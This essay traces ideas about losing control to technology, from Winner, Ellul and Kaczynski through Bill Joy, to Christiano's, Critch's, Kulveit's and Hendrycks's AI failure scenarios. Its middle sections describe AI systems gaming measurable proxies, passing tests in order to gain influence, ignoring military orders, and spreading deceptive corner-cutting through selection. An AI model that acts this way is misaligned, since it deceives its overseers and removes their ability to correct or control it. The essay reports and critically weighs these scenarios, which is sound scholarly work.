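Reverse adaptation is easier when outsiders can't judge what an organisation tells them. Winner argued that people knew a shrinking share of what there was to know, because each specialist understood only a small part of society's machinery and took the rest on trust. Computers made this worse by hiding procedures that clerks had once carried out in the open.

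One result is that the person in charge may be unable to change course. On 1 August 1914, Kaiser Wilhelm II ordered the German army to mobilise, then heard that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to stop the advance in the west. Moltke said it could not be done. One of the army's 40 corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies. The arrangements had taken a year to make.

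Winner acknowledged the historian Barbara Tuchman's evidence that Germany could have halted the plan. The case still shows how a ruler who doesn't understand a system depends on the experts who do, but it is a poor example of a machine that no one can stop.

Complexity also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, Lieutenant William Calley's defence was that he was a minor part of a vast organisation. His superiors could say they were too far away to know what was happening. Winner expected the same difficulty with computers. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky had argued that a programmer might not deserve full credit or responsibility for a program that evolved in ways its maker couldn't understand. Winner asked what would stop such a program from becoming lethal.

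In another of Winner's military examples, the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advised the Pentagon, found in 1966 that bombing North Vietnam had had no measurable direct effect on the North's ability to support the war in the South. Intelligence reports gave careful counts of the bridges, roads and railway tracks destroyed, but did not connect these figures to the enemy's ability and will to fight, which the bombing was meant to reduce.

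### "What failure looks like"

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from this kind of error and describes two connected scenarios. Both assume that researchers fail to make AI systems that try to do what their operators want.

The first scenario depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. A campaign that wants Bob's vote can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide which candidate would bring about the society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching the goals people can measure.

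Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, so the police record 500. One reform prevents 100 crimes and lowers the recorded figure to 450. A second reform makes reporting so tedious that victims report only a quarter of crimes, which lowers the figure to 250 without preventing any crime. An AI system that minimizes the recorded figure will choose the second reform.

Pursuing a proxy doesn't always go this badly. Suppose each strategy's score is the sum of its real benefit and an unrelated distortion. If both follow the same bell curve around zero, on average half of the best strategy's score is real benefit, and trying more strategies still helps. But if extreme distortions are much more common than extreme benefits, the highest scores come almost entirely from distortion. Christiano's scenario similarly requires manipulation to eventually become a much easier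 way to score well than helping. That is plausible when the target is how safe people feel, but less plausible when it is whether a bridge stays up.

Christiano expects the problem to spread through several institutions. Companies would profit mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors would own more and more on paper, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking their money was having an effect. The police would hide their failures, and laws would mainly appear to help.

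At first people notice problems with the proxies and improve them. Later the system becomes too complicated for people to reason about, so they have to repair it by trial and error as well, using another measurable target. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Many people really are richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

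In the second scenario, some AI systems try to gain influence for its own sake. Training selects systems that perform well on a given task. A system that sought influence would also perform well, because doing so would gain it more influence. Testing might not reveal the problem, since passing the tests would help the system gain influence too.

Christiano didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried that many goals would give a system reason to do so, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was capable of seeking influence strategically. He thought influence-seeking was very plausible by default, and possible but less likely if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

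Such systems would behave well until people could no longer recover from many of them failing together, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster. People could also lose control without any obvious disaster. Military leaders could give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignored it. Unlike the Kaiser, whose general explained his refusal, they might not be told why.

### Could people change course?

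Reviewers of Christiano's post liked it but thought it had too little concrete detail. One reviewer described the second scenario as the more familiar kind of AI takeover, but spread across many systems instead of one.

The scenario of bad proxies is harder to classify. Christiano called it "going out with a whimper", which sounds peaceful but doesn't explain why people who eventually noticed the problem couldn't take back control. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the AI system could stop them from trying.

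Even the quiet scenario probably depends on force, because measurable targets alone would explain how society went wrong but not why it could never recover. If people still controlled the police and the army, they could shut down companies that cheated them, though at great expense. The loss becomes permanent only if AI systems have also taken over the work of police and soldiers, or can persuade the people who do it.

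### The production web

Critch told a similar story driven by competition between companies. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), software companies sell a tool that can do most of a manager's job, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside firms. Staff leave with generous payments, and customers get plenty of cheap goods.

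Regulators can't follow what the firms are doing, and company boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. Competition law is little help because it is designed to prevent harm to consumers, who seem to be doing very well. By the time everyone agrees there is a problem, people depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

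Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with the banks automating instead of being left behind. The ending stays the same because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member.

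But competition doesn't fully explain the ending. A firm whose AI was loyal to its shareholders could automate just as quickly and trade just as well, and would still spend its wealth on them. Critch's firms have objectives that came out of training and nobody understands, so his story also includes AI systems with the wrong goals. Loyal firms could still destroy the air and water, for the same reason that Hardin's herdsmen overgraze. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the competitive pressure.

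### Culture without human hosts

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, including beliefs, customs and art. Until now, culture has needed human hosts, because an idea lasts only if people remember it and pass it on. Ideas that destroy their hosts therefore tend to disappear. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century and have almost none today. Culture's dependence on people is another form of implicit alignment, because it tends to eliminate such ideas without anyone having to decide that they are bad.

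This protection has never been strong, because the need for human hosts removes only ideas harmful enough to stop their own spread. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries, but the custom lasted because they could still grow up and have children.

The advertisers Winner describes could change what people wanted, but they still needed people to want something. AI might remove even that limit. If AI systems write, recommend and respond to much of what circulates, an idea could spread among them without benefiting any person. For now this is more speculative than the argument about jobs, because AI systems learn largely from human writing and people still choose much of what they read.

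### Which of Winner's ideas comes closest?

Winner's concept of drift fits Christiano's scenario poorly. The Skolt herders got the faster roundup they wanted, and the harm came from effects they had not considered. In the crime example, the harm comes from what the city asked for, and Christiano predicted this kind of failure in advance. Better forecasting is the usual cure for drift, but it might not help here, because a forecasting system could learn to reassure people if they judged it by how satisfied they were with its forecasts.

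The production web is closer to drift because it develops through many small steps that each seem harmless. But Winner described drift as movement in many directions towards uncertain destinations, while competition in Critch's story always pushes towards more automation.

Reverse adaptation is the closer precursor to Christiano's first scenario. In both, something measurable replaces the thing people cared about. But Winner's teachers may stop valuing good writing, while the residents of Christiano's city still want to be safe and wrongly believe that they are. Honest reporting is therefore more likely to help in the city, where an accurate count of crimes would anger residents, than in the school, where an accurate report on pupils' writing would change little if nobody minded. The two problems could also occur together, and people who had stopped caring about a goal would be unlikely to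 check whether AI was meeting it.

Winner's organisations that invent missions and shortages resemble Christiano's influence-seeking systems. Christiano gives corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of the same pattern. Unlike Winner, he can explain how it might arise in a machine that has no job or budget to protect, since training keeps whatever scores well.

Winner explained reverse adaptation through habit, dependence and self-interest, which work fairly slowly and which people sometimes resist. The recent accounts mainly add that an AI system can try thousands of strategies, and that training can strengthen the ones that exploit a bad measure even if nobody intends it. Researchers can also study this in a laboratory, as El and Zou did with models trained to win over an audience.

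### Who decides?

Winner wrote more about politics than the recent accounts do. He thought most reformers treated technology as something that needs legislation, and wanted to predict its risks, calculate its costs and distribute both fairly. He argued that technology is itself a kind of legislation, because large technical systems settle how people work, travel and communicate, much as a constitution settles how they govern themselves. People had accepted these arrangements without debate, a condition he called "somnambulism (rather than determinism)".

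Winner concluded that people who want a particular kind of society need technologies that suit it. He was interested in worker-run factories, self-sufficient communities and experiments in direct democracy. He did not show that these could supply a large modern population, but they raise the question of who should have a say before a system is built.

Christiano mostly writes about what "we" want and how "we" lose control. In the crime example, though, somebody chose recorded crime as the target. A mayor facing an election may prefer that figure, while residents of a poor district might want to know how quickly the police come when they call. AI could make a bad choice much more harmful, but the disagreement about what to measure exists before AI is involved.

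Critch's account is closer to politics than it looks. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop it, commented under the name tkgilbert that the idea was meant to describe a principled relationship between markets and states. Critch also recommends learning from organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, and names Todd La Porte among the social scientists who studied them. La Porte had encouraged Winner's work, and Winner thanked him in his preface. But in his post Critch says little about who should decide how much competition is tolerable.

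Winner's own language can hide this too. Seymour Melman, a critic of military spending, objected to the idea of autonomous weapons systems because "men may be captives, but only of other men." Winner thought criticisms like this made a great deal of sense but left out the ways technical systems limit everyone, including the people in charge.

The later history of Sevettijärvi supports them both. Nobody planned the snowmobile's effects on the herders in the 1960s. But soon after Finland joined the European Union in 1995, the government began subsidising owners of larger herds and gave nothing to people with fewer than 80 reindeer. In 2002 this threshold excluded 18 of the 41 households still herding. According to Itkonen, 85% of the herders had objected to the policy shortly after it began.

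## From the Unabomber manifesto to Bill Joy's essay of 2000

In April 2000 the magazine *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned that new technologies might lead to human extinction. Part of Joy's worry came from a passage by the terrorist Theodore Kaczynski, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had quoted in a book the year before. Kaczynski had taken much of his account of technology from Ellul, so some of Ellul's ideas did reach people who build computers, but they had changed a good deal by then.

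### The crimes and the manifesto

Kaczynski was a mathematician who gave up his university post in 1969 and later lived in a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he posted or planted bombs that killed Hugh Scrutton, who owned a computer shop; Thomas Mosser, an advertising executive; and Gilbert Murray, who ran a forestry association. The bombs also injured 23 other people, according to the political theorist Sean Fleming, whose study of Kaczynski's papers is the best guide to where his ideas came from (Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*).

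In 1995 Kaczynski threatened more killings unless newspapers published his 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future". *The Washington Post* printed it that September. His brother's family recognised the style and contacted the police, and the FBI arrested him in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998 and remained in prison until his death in 2023.

UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) quotes Fleming's summary of the manifesto, which comes to five claims:

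1. Modern technology is a single system that keeps itself going and that people don't control.
2. Human biology and psychology are badly suited to life in a technological society.
3. If the system keeps developing, it will destroy humanity or subordinate it completely.
4. Nobody can reform a system that nobody controls, so only a revolution can prevent the catastrophe.
5. Left-wing activism is a false rebellion that distracts people from technology.

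Kaczynski's best argument for the first claim is that a technology can start out optional and become necessary. When cars were new, nobody had to own one, and people who walked lost nothing. But once most people drove, jobs and shops moved out of walking distance and traffic laws restricted walkers. Everyone then needed a car or a bus, although no one had voted to make walking impractical.

Kaczynski concluded that technology can never take a step back unless the whole system collapses, but his example of the car doesn't show this. Amsterdam was filling with cars in the 1960s, and its residents campaigned successfully to give much of the street back to cyclists and pedestrians. That took decades of political effort, so he was right that reversal is hard, but it didn't require the system to collapse.

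### What came from Ellul

Before the archives opened, writers had to guess at Kaczynski's sources from similarities between texts. Fleming used the journals, drafts and letters that the FBI took from the cabin, along with later letters from prison, and found that Kaczynski's critique of technology came mainly from Ellul. Ellul's first law of self-augmentation, that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilisation, reappears in the manifesto in nearly the same words. So does Ellul's view that people can't keep the good techniques and discard the bad. Kaczynski's example was medicine, which depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing and on a rich society to pay for the equipment.

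Kaczynski drew his psychology from other sources. He believed that people need to pursue goals that take real effort, and to reach a reasonable share of them. He called this the "power process". He argued that because industrial society makes survival easy, people turn to "surrogate activities" such as sport, research or activism, which cannot satisfy the need. Fleming traces both ideas to the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. "Oversocialization", meaning that people absorb society's rules so deeply that they feel powerless, appears to come from the biologist René Dubos. Kaczynski took his notion of wild nature from the environmental historian Roderick Nash.

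Several plausible guesses about Kaczynski's sources turned out to be wrong. One scholar had placed the manifesto in a tradition of German right-wing writing against industry, but Fleming found no sign that Kaczynski had read Oswald Spengler or the other authors in question. Kaczynski had not read Mumford either when he sent the manifesto to the newspapers. Texts about runaway technology can closely resemble each other without any borrowing, which is a good reason to be cautious about assuming influence between the other pairs of older and newer writers.

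By 1995 Kaczynski had read Ellul's books on technology, propaganda and revolution, but not those on anarchism. Fleming's list does not include the theological books, which Ellul considered the other half of his argument. Kaczynski kept Ellul's diagnosis but replaced his hope and his ethics of nonpower with revolution. Mosaic's *The Unabomber, Technology, Nihilism, and a World without Moral Order* (2023) recounts that the two men corresponded, but Ellul never became an anti-technology radical.

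### Dependence without surrender

Near the end of the manifesto, Kaczynski asked what would happen if computer scientists built machines that could do everything better than people can. He considered two possibilities.

In the first, people let the machines make all the decisions. Kaczynski thought people would let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions gave better results. He did not expect anyone to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it. As society grew more complicated, nobody would be capable of making the decisions that kept it running. People would then depend on the machines so much that "turning them off would amount to suicide."

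In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the large systems, while ordinary people control at most their own cars and computers. Since nobody needs ordinary people's work, they are a burden to the elite. A ruthless elite might kill them, and a milder one might persuade them to have fewer children until they died out. A kind elite would keep them healthy and occupied, and would treat anyone dissatisfied as ill. Kaczynski thought such people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. Butler had pictured people under the rule of machines the same way in his letter of 1863.

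The first possibility is very close to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also describe people who delegate one decision after another for good reasons and can't take them back. The second resembles the concentration of power that Mumford warned of, in which a dominant minority has an automatic system at its disposal.

Elsewhere in the manifesto, Kaczynski came closer than Ellul to the idea of implicit alignment. He wrote that the system feeds people because it couldn't function if they starved, and looks after their minds because it couldn't function if too many became depressed or rebelled. He meant this as a criticism, since it showed that the system met human needs only to keep itself running. Together with the passage about an elite that no longer needs workers, this point makes up most of Kulveit's argument, but Kaczynski never combined them. He thought the system was already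 intolerable in 1995, so he had little interest in what people still stood to lose.

However, the passage doesn't show that depending on a system means losing control of it. People already depend on electricity so completely that switching it off everywhere would kill millions, yet they still replace power stations, change the rules for the companies that run them and vote on how to generate the power. People who can't stop using a system lose control of it only if they also can't change it a part at a time. Kaczynski's answer was that nobody would understand the system well enough to change it. That might happen, but it is a much stronger claim than dependence, and it needs evidence.

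### Kurzweil's quotation

Kurzweil quoted the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and named its author only afterwards. His outlook was very different from Kaczynski's, since he looked forward to machines more intelligent than people and expected people to merge with them. He still thought Kaczynski had made a strong case about the damage done by industrialisation, but he objected to the remedy. He argued that there are too many people and too little nature left for humanity to go back, so we are stuck with technology.

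Joy met Kurzweil at a conference in 1998, read an early copy of the book, and found this the most troubling part. He reprinted the passage in *Wired* and wrote that he saw some merit in its reasoning. That must have been hard, because one of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he might have been a target too. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane.

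The excerpt in *Wired* ends just before a paragraph in which Kaczynski considered what would happen if AI research failed. He thought work would still require people, and the system would demand ever more training, reliability and obedience from them. This is much closer to the society Ellul described in 1954. Without that paragraph, Joy's readers got a forecast about intelligent machines with little of the theory of technique behind it. Kaczynski doesn't name Ellul in the passage, so they also couldn't tell where his view of technology came from.

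The claim that humanity could drift into dependency on machines was soon treated as Joy's own. *Bill Joy's Fears* (Kilty, 2000) goes through his essay premise by premise and lists this one first.

Joy also quoted a passage from the roboticist Hans Moravec that is even closer to the recent economic argument. Moravec expected robotic industries in a completely free market to compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices beyond what people could afford. People would die out because they could not buy what they needed to live. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment. Moravec thought governments could hold it off, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people. He modeled his argument on the fate of South American marsupials when placental mammals arrived from the north, so it came from biology and economics rather than from Ellul.

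### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy's own argument was mostly about a different danger, that one malicious person or one accident might one day do as much harm as an army. The worst weapons of the twentieth century needed rare materials, large factories or secret knowledge, so a government could hope to control them. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics might eventually need little more than knowledge, and that their products might be able to copy themselves. If a machine and all its copies each made one copy an hour, there would be more than a billion of them after 30 hours, provided they had enough resources and none were destroyed.

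The Kaczynski passage that had troubled Joy describes people losing control through a long series of sensible choices, without anyone doing wrong. Joy's main scenario instead involves someone making a terrible mistake or committing a terrible crime. The two need different remedies, because keeping dangerous knowledge from murderers does not stop an office from letting software make its decisions.

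Joy proposed relinquishment, in which people would give up developing the technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was biological weapons, which the United States abandoned on its own in 1969 and most other countries renounced by treaty in 1972. He wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic oath. He recognised that checking compliance would be difficult, especially inside private companies.

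The precedent is weaker than Joy needed. The treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after signing it. On Olson's reasoning, one would expect this when nobody can check whether signatories comply.

Relinquishment also requires that people be able to give up one part of technology and keep the rest, which Ellul and Kaczynski both denied. Joy wanted to keep computers and most of medicine. He accepted Kaczynski's forecast as at least a serious possibility, but rejected the premise that was supposed to make it inevitable, that technology is an indivisible system.

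### The replies

Joy's standing helped the essay spread. He had co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. Karin (2000), who directed an American supercomputing partnership, noted that Joy was repeating his concerns at Aspen Institute meetings and on CNN.

The most substantial early criticism of Joy's essay appeared within weeks, when Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused him of tunnel vision. John Seely Brown was chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid studied the social side of technology at Berkeley. They pointed out that futurists of the 1950s had predicted a small nuclear reactor in every home. From an engineering standpoint the spread of nuclear power looked unstoppable, but protesters, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties slowed it to a crawl. Genetically modified food had looked just as unstoppable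 in early 1999. A year later, Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds and the industry was struggling with consumer boycotts.

Brown and Duguid thought that technology and society shape each other. Thomas Malthus predicted that population would outrun food, and H. G. Wells that technology would crush society, and both helped to prevent what they predicted by warning people about it. Brown and Duguid called these "self-unfulfilling prophecies" and thought Joy's might be another. They were grateful to him for raising the alarm, but thought he had given too little attention to how people might respond.

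This is a good answer to anyone who thinks technology develops by itself. But a nuclear power station is huge and expensive and runs on a rare material, which makes it the kind of technology Joy thought people could control. In the same decades, governments built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads despite the protests, because they wanted them. Boycotts worked against modified food because the companies needed customers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could weaken that kind of pressure just when people most wanted to apply it.

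Brown and Duguid were least convincing about robots. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or common sense of a five-year-old, and that robots could not threaten society until they could survive a committee meeting or pass a law. The first judgement is long out of date. The second assumes that a machine has to join human institutions itself, but Kaczynski's passage requires only that the people on the committee rely on its advice. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accepted that self-replicating technologies pose a profound challenge, but still thought that prophecies like Joy's exaggerate the threats and understate the solutions.

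Kurzweil replied that Joy's dangers were real but his remedy was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology comes out of hundreds of small advances in many fields, most of them useful, so a government could not cancel it as a single project. Stopping all of those advances would take a totalitarian state, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He supported narrower limits, such as a rule against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment. Although Kurzweil was an optimist, he was closer to Ellul on this point than Joy was, because he and Ellul both thought that techniques are too entangled to separate.

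Kurzweil's evidence that defences can keep up was that computer viruses replicate themselves but have never destroyed the networks they live on. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the owner of an infected computer can wipe it and restore a backup, which nobody could do for the biosphere.

### Joy and Bostrom's paper of 2002

Two years after Joy's essay, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) set out the taxonomy that Kulveit and colleagues discuss in their 2025 article. If Bostrom drew on Joy, a continuous line of influence would run from Ellul to that article.

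Bostrom divided existential disasters into sudden extinctions ("bangs"), futures in which humanity never develops further ("crunches"), futures that realise only a narrow band of what is desirable ("shrieks"), and slow, irreversible losses of what people value ("whimpers"). He tried to rank the bangs by probability and put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. He argued, as Joy had, that nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because it doesn't need rare isotopes or big factories. He also thought a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to build than a defence against it, which counts directly against Kurzweil's optimism.

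But Joy and Bostrom both used the work of the engineer Eric Drexler, who had described self-replicating machines and "active shields" against them in the 1980s, and this could also explain the similarities. Their shared interest in nanotechnology therefore doesn't show that Bostrom got the idea from Joy, and even a citation in a footnote would show only that he knew Joy's essay. Ellul's influence is well documented as far as Joy, but after that it is conjecture.

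The connection would be weak in any case, because by 2002 the subject had become extinction and the loss of humanity's potential. Ellul's central concern, that people in a comfortable and efficient society no longer choose their own ends, is closest to Bostrom's categories of "shrieks" and "whimpers". But those categories describe what a civilisation loses and cover little of the methods and habits that Ellul blamed.

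### Self-propagating systems and natural selection

Kaczynski published a more elaborate theory from prison in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). Its main concept is the self-propagating system, anything that tends to promote its own survival and growth, such as a species, company, political movement or state. He argued that natural selection acts on all such systems and, in the short term, favours those that seek immediate advantage with little regard for the long term.

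Kaczynski's example was a forest divided among small rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more trees can grow more food, support more soldiers and conquer its neighbours. Those neighbours may be wiser to preserve their forest, but they will be defeated before they see the benefit. By the time the soil fails, only kingdoms that cleared their forests are left. In earlier times such a collapse was local. Kaczynski thought modern transport and communications had produced systems that compete across the planet, so the next collapse could destroy nearly everything.

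In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the same kind of reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection needs variation, a way for traits to pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems can meet all three conditions, since there are many of them, developers copy and modify the successful ones, and companies and armies drop those that perform worse. Hendrycks expected this competition to favour systems that take over people's roles, deceive others and gain power.

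Nobody has to want selfish AI for this to happen. Suppose 1% of AI agents cut corners in a way their users can't detect, and this makes them slightly more effective, so users copy them 10% more often than the others in each round. The agents that cut corners would outnumber the honest ones within 50 rounds, which might not take long with software.

The argument is weakest on the question of who does the selecting. Dog breeders also rely on variation and inheritance, and they produce animals friendlier than wolves. If buyers can recognise honest AI and prefer it, selection favours honesty. Hendrycks expected people to steadily lose influence over selection as AI systems worked faster and with less supervision. He recommended designing the systems' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

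The competitors in Kaczynski's theory are mostly organisations, whether or not they use AI, and he expected them to ruin the planet and themselves. Hendrycks's are AI agents, which could flourish after people had lost their influence. The similarity between the theories is not evidence that one borrowed from the other, because Butler was already applying Darwin to machines in 1863. Kaczynski had also long been interested in Darwin. Fleming shows that he saw nature as a violent struggle for survival and used this view to justify his own violence.

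The theory also undermines Kaczynski's remedy, a revolution to destroy industrial society. If the revolution succeeded, the survivors would form competing groups, and any group that got a few factories working would have an enormous advantage over its neighbours. Kaczynski had already worried in the manifesto that power-hungry people would want to restart the factories, and his later theory implies that they would win.

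### Why the premise doesn't lead to violence

Kurzweil, Joy and Kaczynski all took seriously the idea that people might gradually become dependent on machines. Kurzweil welcomed the machines, Joy wanted to ban the most dangerous kinds of research, and Kaczynski murdered people. Because the idea is compatible with all three responses, it can't by itself justify any of them.

To get from the premise to terrorism, Kaczynski also needed to believe that no reform could work, that the collapse of industrial society would be better than its survival, that bombs would help bring it about, and that killing people for this purpose was permissible. Someone can accept everything he wrote about dependence and still reject all four of these beliefs.

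Kaczynski argued against reform on the grounds that laws and customs always break down eventually, while a technology, once invented, remains available. But a world without industry would also have to rely on customs to stay that way, and for much longer. He was prepared to leave that problem to people living centuries later. Reformers could just as reasonably say that a law is worth having if it holds for a few generations.

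Kaczynski admitted that the world could no longer feed its population without advanced technology, and that many people would die if the system broke down suddenly. Moen (2018), in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, concludes that the case for ending industrial society by terrorism must be rejected, particularly by anyone who wants a good future for humanity. According to Moen, Kaczynski's reasoning is driven by the ethical assumption that any bombed-out world would be better than any technological civilisation. On that assumption, an attack is worth attempting even if it will probably fail, just as a prisoner in a concentration camp has reason to attempt a dangerous escape. Very few people who fear losing control to machines share this assumption, and most of them are afraid for the same people a collapse would kill.

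The bombs made no sense even as tactics. If Ellul was right that individual inventors hardly matter, killing a scientist changes nothing, since another will soon do the same work. Kaczynski seems to have known this at the outset. In a 1971 journal entry that Fleming quotes, he called his motive personal revenge and added, "I do not expect to accomplish anything by it." Fleming argues that the revenge was also political, because it was aimed at a scientific and bureaucratic establishment that Kaczynski blamed for destroying freedom, but that doesn't mean he had a plan for changing it.

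Kaczynski eventually found readers, and a few of them have been violent. UnHerd reports Fleming's account of a Mexican group that began sending bombs to scientists in 2011, and ICCT's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022) notes that the gunman who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo quoted him, although Kaczynski rejected racial ideology. It is difficult to tell whether his crimes made Ellul harder to cite. They certainly made it harder for Joy to say that one passage in the manifesto deserved an answer. Joy was right to say so, because the people who design these systems were best placed to answer it.

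## Accelerationists who welcomed capital's escape from human control

Kurzweil looked forward to intelligent machines because he expected people to merge with them. The English philosopher Nick Land looked forward to them too, but didn't expect people to gain anything from them. In the 1990s he described an economy slipping out of human control, much as Kulveit and colleagues would thirty years later, and he thought people should let it happen.

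Land holds the most extreme form of accelerationism, a family of theories in favour of speeding up capitalism or technology instead of restraining it. Most accelerationists are more hopeful for humanity than he is, so they have to explain why a process nobody controls should turn out well for people.

### Marx and his French readers

In notes of 1858 known as the "Fragment on Machines", Karl Marx compared a craftsman's tool with an automatic factory. The tool depends on the craftsman's skill, but in the factory the machine has the skill, and the workers watch over it and keep it running. Marx called them its "conscious linkages", and wrote that the science behind the machinery acts on them as "an alien power". Mumford's megamachine also has people as its parts, but Marx was more optimistic. Mackay and Avanessian, in *#ACCELERATE#*, a 2014 collection of accelerationist texts, explain that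 he thought machinery would undermine capitalism, because profit depends on workers' labour and machinery keeps reducing the labour that production needs. If the workers took over the machines, he thought, they could use the time saved to develop themselves.

In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari argued that capitalism dissolves old customs and loyalties, then props up some of them to keep order. They asked whether revolutionaries should want poor countries to withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin proposed. They suggested instead going further in the direction the market was already moving, to "accelerate the process". They hoped this would lead out of capitalism, but later advised more caution.

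The French Marxist Jacques Camatte drew the opposite conclusion in 1973. He thought capital had become independent of human will and had adapted people to itself so thoroughly that no class remained to overthrow it. In his view, the productive forces were still growing, but now for capital instead of people. He concluded that people could only leave, which meant giving up industrial production as well as capitalism.

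These writers disagree mainly about whether people can separate the machines from the market that develops them. Marx thought they could. Camatte and Land thought they couldn't, but Camatte wanted to abandon both the machines and the market, while Land wanted to keep them.

### Capital as an artificial intelligence

Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick until 1998. The writings in his *Fanged Noumena* (2011) mix philosophy with science fiction and horror. It is often hard to tell how literally he means them, but the theory behind them is fairly consistent.

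"Machinic Desire" (1993) builds on Deleuze and Guattari's view that desire produces things and is more than a feeling of lack. According to 421's *Nick Land*, Land took this to mean that desire is an impersonal process that passes through people and doesn't belong to them. He described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity.

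In his May 1994 talk "Meltdown", Land said that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth. Epoch Magazine explains the singularity as the point at which markets, machinery and intelligence become so tightly integrated that capitalism runs as an independent, inhuman circuit. d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* quotes Land's best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

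Land's later essay "Teleoplexy" (2014) contains a more sober version of the invasion from the future, which needs no time travel because the future affects the present only through people's expectations. The price of an asset depends on what investors expect it to earn, so things that don't exist yet can attract money and labour today. For example, a company with no product can raise billions if investors believe it will build a very powerful AI. These expectations can be wrong, as investors in many railway companies discovered in the 1840s.

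Land's theory is based on positive feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback, because it turns the heating off when the room gets warm. A microphone too near its loudspeaker produces positive feedback, because the speaker amplifies the sound, the microphone picks it up again, and the noise grows into a howl. Land thought capitalism worked like the microphone. People save some of what they produce and spend it on better equipment, which lets them produce and save more. He thought this loop entangled technology and commerce so closely that he treated them as one process. In his theory, governments, regulators and central banks act as thermostats, and he regarded nearly all politics as an attempt to control an explosion.

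"Teleoplexy" is Land's word for a purpose that has twisted back on itself. People built machinery as a means to other things, but producing more and better machinery has become the goal. Land knew that critics of modern life had always complained about this, and Winner's reverse adaptation is one version of the complaint. Land thought their description was accurate but didn't accept that it was a reason to object.

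Land also thought that AI and capitalism were a single development. He regarded the market as already a kind of intelligence, because it collects information as prices and moves resources towards whatever has worked. As computers take over more of the trading, designing and investing, the market gets better at this and more money goes into improving it. He expected that it would eventually direct capital into automation, self-replication and an intelligence explosion. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he wrote of this process that "mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

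### What is right and wrong in Land's theory

Land gives no model of the feedback loop, but a standard one from economics shows what "temporary" would mean. Suppose a country's output is the square root of the product of its number of machines and its number of workers. Doubling both doubles output. Doubling only the machines raises output by about 41%, because there aren't enough people to run them. Each further investment adds less, so growth that relies on investment alone slows toward zero. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, doubling the machines is enough to double output. In this model, capital's growth depends on people only until full automation, which is also the turning point in Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

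However, the model doesn't show that the machines would stop serving people. Capital escapes in Land's sense only if people also stop owning the machines or lose control of the systems that manage them. Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument has the same problem, but they try to address it. Land hardly does, though he suggests that our legal ideas of property and personhood are too crude to show who or what is really in charge.

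*The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a scholarly article on Land, reaches a similar verdict. It credits him with following real and important tendencies in capitalism, but finds contradictions that cast doubt on capital's supposed break from human subjectivity. Spike Art Magazine is more sympathetic and suggests that his scenario has partly arrived, though as a slow erosion of people's intellect and labour protections rather than a sudden singularity.

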